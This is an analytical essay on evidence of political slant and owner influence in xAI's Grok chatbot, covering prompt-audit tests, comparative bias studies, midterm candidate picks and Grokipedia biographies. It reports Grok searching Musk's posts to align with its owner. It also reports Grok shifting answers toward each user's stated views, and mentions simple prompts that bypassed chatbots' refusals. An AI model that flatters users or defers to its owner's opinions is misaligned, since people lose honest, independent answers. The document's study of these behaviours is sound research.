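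The perfect score on Grok is less impressive than it sounds. Kröger and Barkett wrote the biased prompt themselves and used only one, so all 37 detections are of the same edit. That edit wasn't subtle, as it told Grok to prioritise traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics". The absence of false alarms also means little, because with a threshold of 0.05 there is about an even chance of having none in 13 unchanged comparisons.

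The experiment's "neutral" starting point was xAI's published Grok 4 prompt. The experiment shows that the test can detect a conservative Christian slant added to that prompt. But the prompt already contained the lines xAI had added in July, which allowed politically incorrect claims and instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of those lines.

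The test also can't show whether answers moved left or right, or whether the change matters. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. They studied only changes to prompts, so an alarm on a live chatbot wouldn't show whether xAI had edited the instructions, retrained the model or altered the search. Daily checks at the 0.05 threshold would produce about 18 false alarms in a year in which nothing changed, unless the auditor corrected for the number of checks.

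The test's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the company's openness. Someone sampling the @grok bot every few hours in July 2025 might well have noticed the unpublished instructions during the 16 hours they were active. But they would have had to start before the change, because the test needs earlier answers for comparison, and ask about topics with little new coverage, because fresh search results could also produce a positive result.

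## Influence through search and training, and tests of later Grok versions

Musk's opinions also influenced some of Grok's answers without any published instruction to use them. Within two days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering some contested questions. The searches were visible because Grok 4 writes out its intermediate steps. When the computer scientist Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which returns only Musk's own posts. The Decoder reported similar searches on abortion and immigration, but no reference to Musk for a question about the best type of mango.

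AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that Grok, when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, found no mention of the election in Musk's latest posts. It still answered that the policies of the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, "could conflict with Elon's vision". So Grok could apply information it already had about Musk's politics when its search found no opinion from him. In most of AFP's tests, though, Grok didn't cite Musk.

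Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model "knows" xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so uses Musk's views as a guide when asked for its own. The effect of rewording the question supports this. When the question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok drew on a range of sources and made tables of the arguments for and against. A hidden instruction to check Musk's opinion on every controversy would presumably have affected both versions. Grok's reply to AFP was that consulting Musk was not "a default or mandated step", but a chatbot's description of its own instructions is poor evidence.

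xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is nearly the same. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". By 13 July a developer's comment in the prompt stated that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder. Two days later xAI added the sentence requiring "independent analysis", and its ban on searching for Grok 4's identity also covered questions about the model's preferences.

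These edits to the system prompt countered Grok 4's tendency to treat Musk's views as relevant, but the tendency was still in the model. A business that used Grok 4 through the API with its own system prompt would not have had the edits, which is why the promised fix to the model mattered.

If Willison and xAI are right, nobody designed this influence. It was still unusually direct, because a new post by Musk could change one of Grok's answers the same day without anyone at xAI editing anything.

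### Musk's turn to training

Musk was losing patience with the system prompt. In June he had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training Grok. On 12 July, four days after the "MechaHitler" posts, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "MechaHitler" and an excessively "woke" chatbot. In the same post, reproduced by the technology site Maginative, he said he had spent several hours "trying to solve this with the system prompt". He blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the underlying model to which the prompt is added, and expected the next one, V7, to be "much better". A day later he complained that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense and not much in the middle.

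The first post doesn't specify who spent those hours, but presumably Musk did. If so, it is rare evidence that he was personally involved, since xAI's chief engineer had insisted in February that Musk had no part in that month's edit. His frustration also fits the Times's results, in which the July prompt moved many answers to the right but about a third to the left.

Developers can change a model's politics through fine-tuning as well as by choosing different text for it to learn from. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which as few as 1,000 examples taught a model to follow instructions it had never seen. After fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each of many further questions, and human raters rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this second model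 scores highly.

The raters need rules about when an answer should take a side, whose views deserve consideration and how to treat a user who disagrees. A developer can write new rules for each release and repeat these stages far more cheaply than training a model from scratch. If Rozado is right that much of the usual left-wing lean comes from fine-tuning, these rules may matter more than the pretraining data Musk complained about.

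Outsiders have no dated file of such rules to compare. The Decoder noted in July 2025 that xAI had not released system cards, the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they train and test their models. But tests of later versions through the API leave out the public system prompt, so they can give some idea of whether training has since moved Grok away from the fairly neutral answers the Times got from unprompted Grok.

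### Grok's lean compared with other chatbots

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six AI models political questions designed by researchers and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the rest of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. These results don't support an xAI spokesperson's statement to Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence".

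All the published percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If that was the number, Grok and Claude differed by a single left-leaning answer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* also objects that the Post limited answers to 30 words, in language simple enough for a ninth-grader, restrictions that hardly any real user sets. Such a tight limit probably pushes a model towards choosing one side, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

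The Post's test measures political leaning and provides little evidence about Musk's influence. The Decoder sees a sign of his influence in Grok's answer on trans rights, which was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, and suspects a deliberate intervention. But many American conservatives hold the same position, so we can't tell from the match whether the answer reflects Musk's views or a general conservative slant on that subject.

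*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Americans placed Grok even further left, judging it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Stanford GSB describes research of this kind in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

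This doesn't contradict the Times, which measured how Grok's answers changed rather than their political position at a given time. Brookings found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. That is modest evidence that xAI's own decisions changed Grok, since new material on the web should have affected its competitors too.

### Different answers for different users

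An average lean can hide large differences between the answers individual users get. In the experiment Timoneda published in September 2026, scripted users chatted with six AI systems and let their views show before asking a political question. For abortion, there were five types of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The other topics were climate change, Catalan independence, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. There were 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and type of user, 7,500 in all.

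Two AI models judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored it. The scale for abortion ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Grok 4.3 took no position in 85% of its answers. When it did take one, it averaged 0.07 for strongly conservative users, close to a total ban, and 4.05 for strongly liberal users, still slightly on the restrictive side. GPT-5.5 leaned more toward legal abortion, averaging 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative users.

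Grok tended not to agree with liberals about abortion, but it did adapt to users on other topics. Its answers about pineapple moved further towards the user's taste than any other system's, and its answers on climate science shifted the most towards the views of skeptics. It was also the only system whose answers on gun control shifted to suit users who had so far talked only about abortion.

Timoneda also compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 3. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Grok's average position stayed about the same, so a test that reported a single score for each version would not have shown the change.

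Grok's results on abortion are based on only 122 answers that took a position. They hold up after a standard correction for the possibility that Grok answered different kinds of users at different rates, but not under the strictest check, which assigns every refusal whichever extreme score would most weaken the result.

The experiment is only indirect evidence of the owner's influence. Timoneda had predicted that Grok would favor conservatives because xAI's leadership had stated a political aim, and it did. But GPT-5.5 also treated the two sides unequally, although OpenAI's stated aim is neutrality, so unequal treatment can arise without an owner wanting it. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced a behavior. Because the experiment used the API, the public prompts that the Times tested are an unlikely cause. Training is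 a more likely one, unless xAI adds hidden instructions to API requests.

### Candidates in the 2026 midterms

Grok's answers looked much more partisan when researchers made it choose between candidates. On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a research team under Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The question gave only the name of the race and told the model to name one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web, and the team asked about each race three times. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the main counts from Convovo's published data, from which the rest of this table follows:

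| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Another candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures, such as those in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), count only answers that named a Republican or a Democrat. By that measure, Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time and GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time. When all answers are counted, Grok chose Republicans 66% of the time and GPT chose Democrats 75% of the time. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

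OpenAI objected that testing through the API doesn't represent using ChatGPT, which it says it designed to be objective by default. The objection has some merit, because both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question. But according to Begeek, Parikh said that simple prompts bypassed these refusals and produced similar recommendations.

The models also researched the candidates differently. Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. IBTimes UK notes that some of the outlets GPT used have content partnerships with OpenAI. Grok's heavy use of X is similar, since Musk's company owns the network.

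Convovo then turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In the smaller trial of 30 races, Grok chose a Democrat the three times it didn't refuse, while GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is in its weights, the numbers set by training, while Grok's depends mainly on its search terms and sources.

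That conclusion may be right about GPT, but search and training are harder to separate in Grok's case. Grok's training or the hidden tokens in each request could lead it to look up crime instead of health care. Convovo also changed two things at once in the follow-up test by giving the models a list of candidates and removing their access to the web. The list may have made Grok more likely to refuse.

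The results are ambiguous evidence of the owners' influence. Grok's choices match the politics of Musk, who has put more than $445 million behind Republican candidates, according to Begeek. But GPT was at least as one-sided, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given to both parties and says he isn't funding anyone in this election. Convovo's figures therefore measure how the models lean when asked a particular kind of question. Any link to Musk would have to come from the hidden instructions or the choice of sources, and nobody outside xAI knows what determines either.

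### Grokipedia and the politicians Musk supports

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate Musk's preferences from conservatism in general. It compares the biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, with those in Wikipedia. For every sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two, and the shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's.

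In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democratic biographies barely differed, with an average shift of 0.001. This looks like favoritism towards one party, but the politicians' voting records explain it better. Koch and Posztos had scores for 1,022 members of Congress, past and present, on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In November the shift followed this line:

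shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3. Democrats to the left of that point move left and the rest move right, so their shifts largely cancel out. Grokipedia moves politicians further apart, but not evenly, since a politician with a score of zero moves right by 0.067. The comparison can't show whether this rightward shift comes from a conservative slant in Grokipedia or a liberal one in Wikipedia.

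To test whether Musk's own politics influenced the shift, Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where his political spending group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in 2024 or 2026 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The first group's biographies shifted right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156. The difference of 0.016 is well within the margin of error (−0.039 to 0.072). A large extra shift for Musk's candidates is therefore unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out a small one.

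Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They didn't test whether other language models do the same, and their classifier can't fully distinguish endorsing a position from describing it. Their spending test covers only the candidates Musk backed with money. An owner could leave those biographies alone and still influence articles on the subjects he cares about most, such as immigration, birth rates or his own companies.
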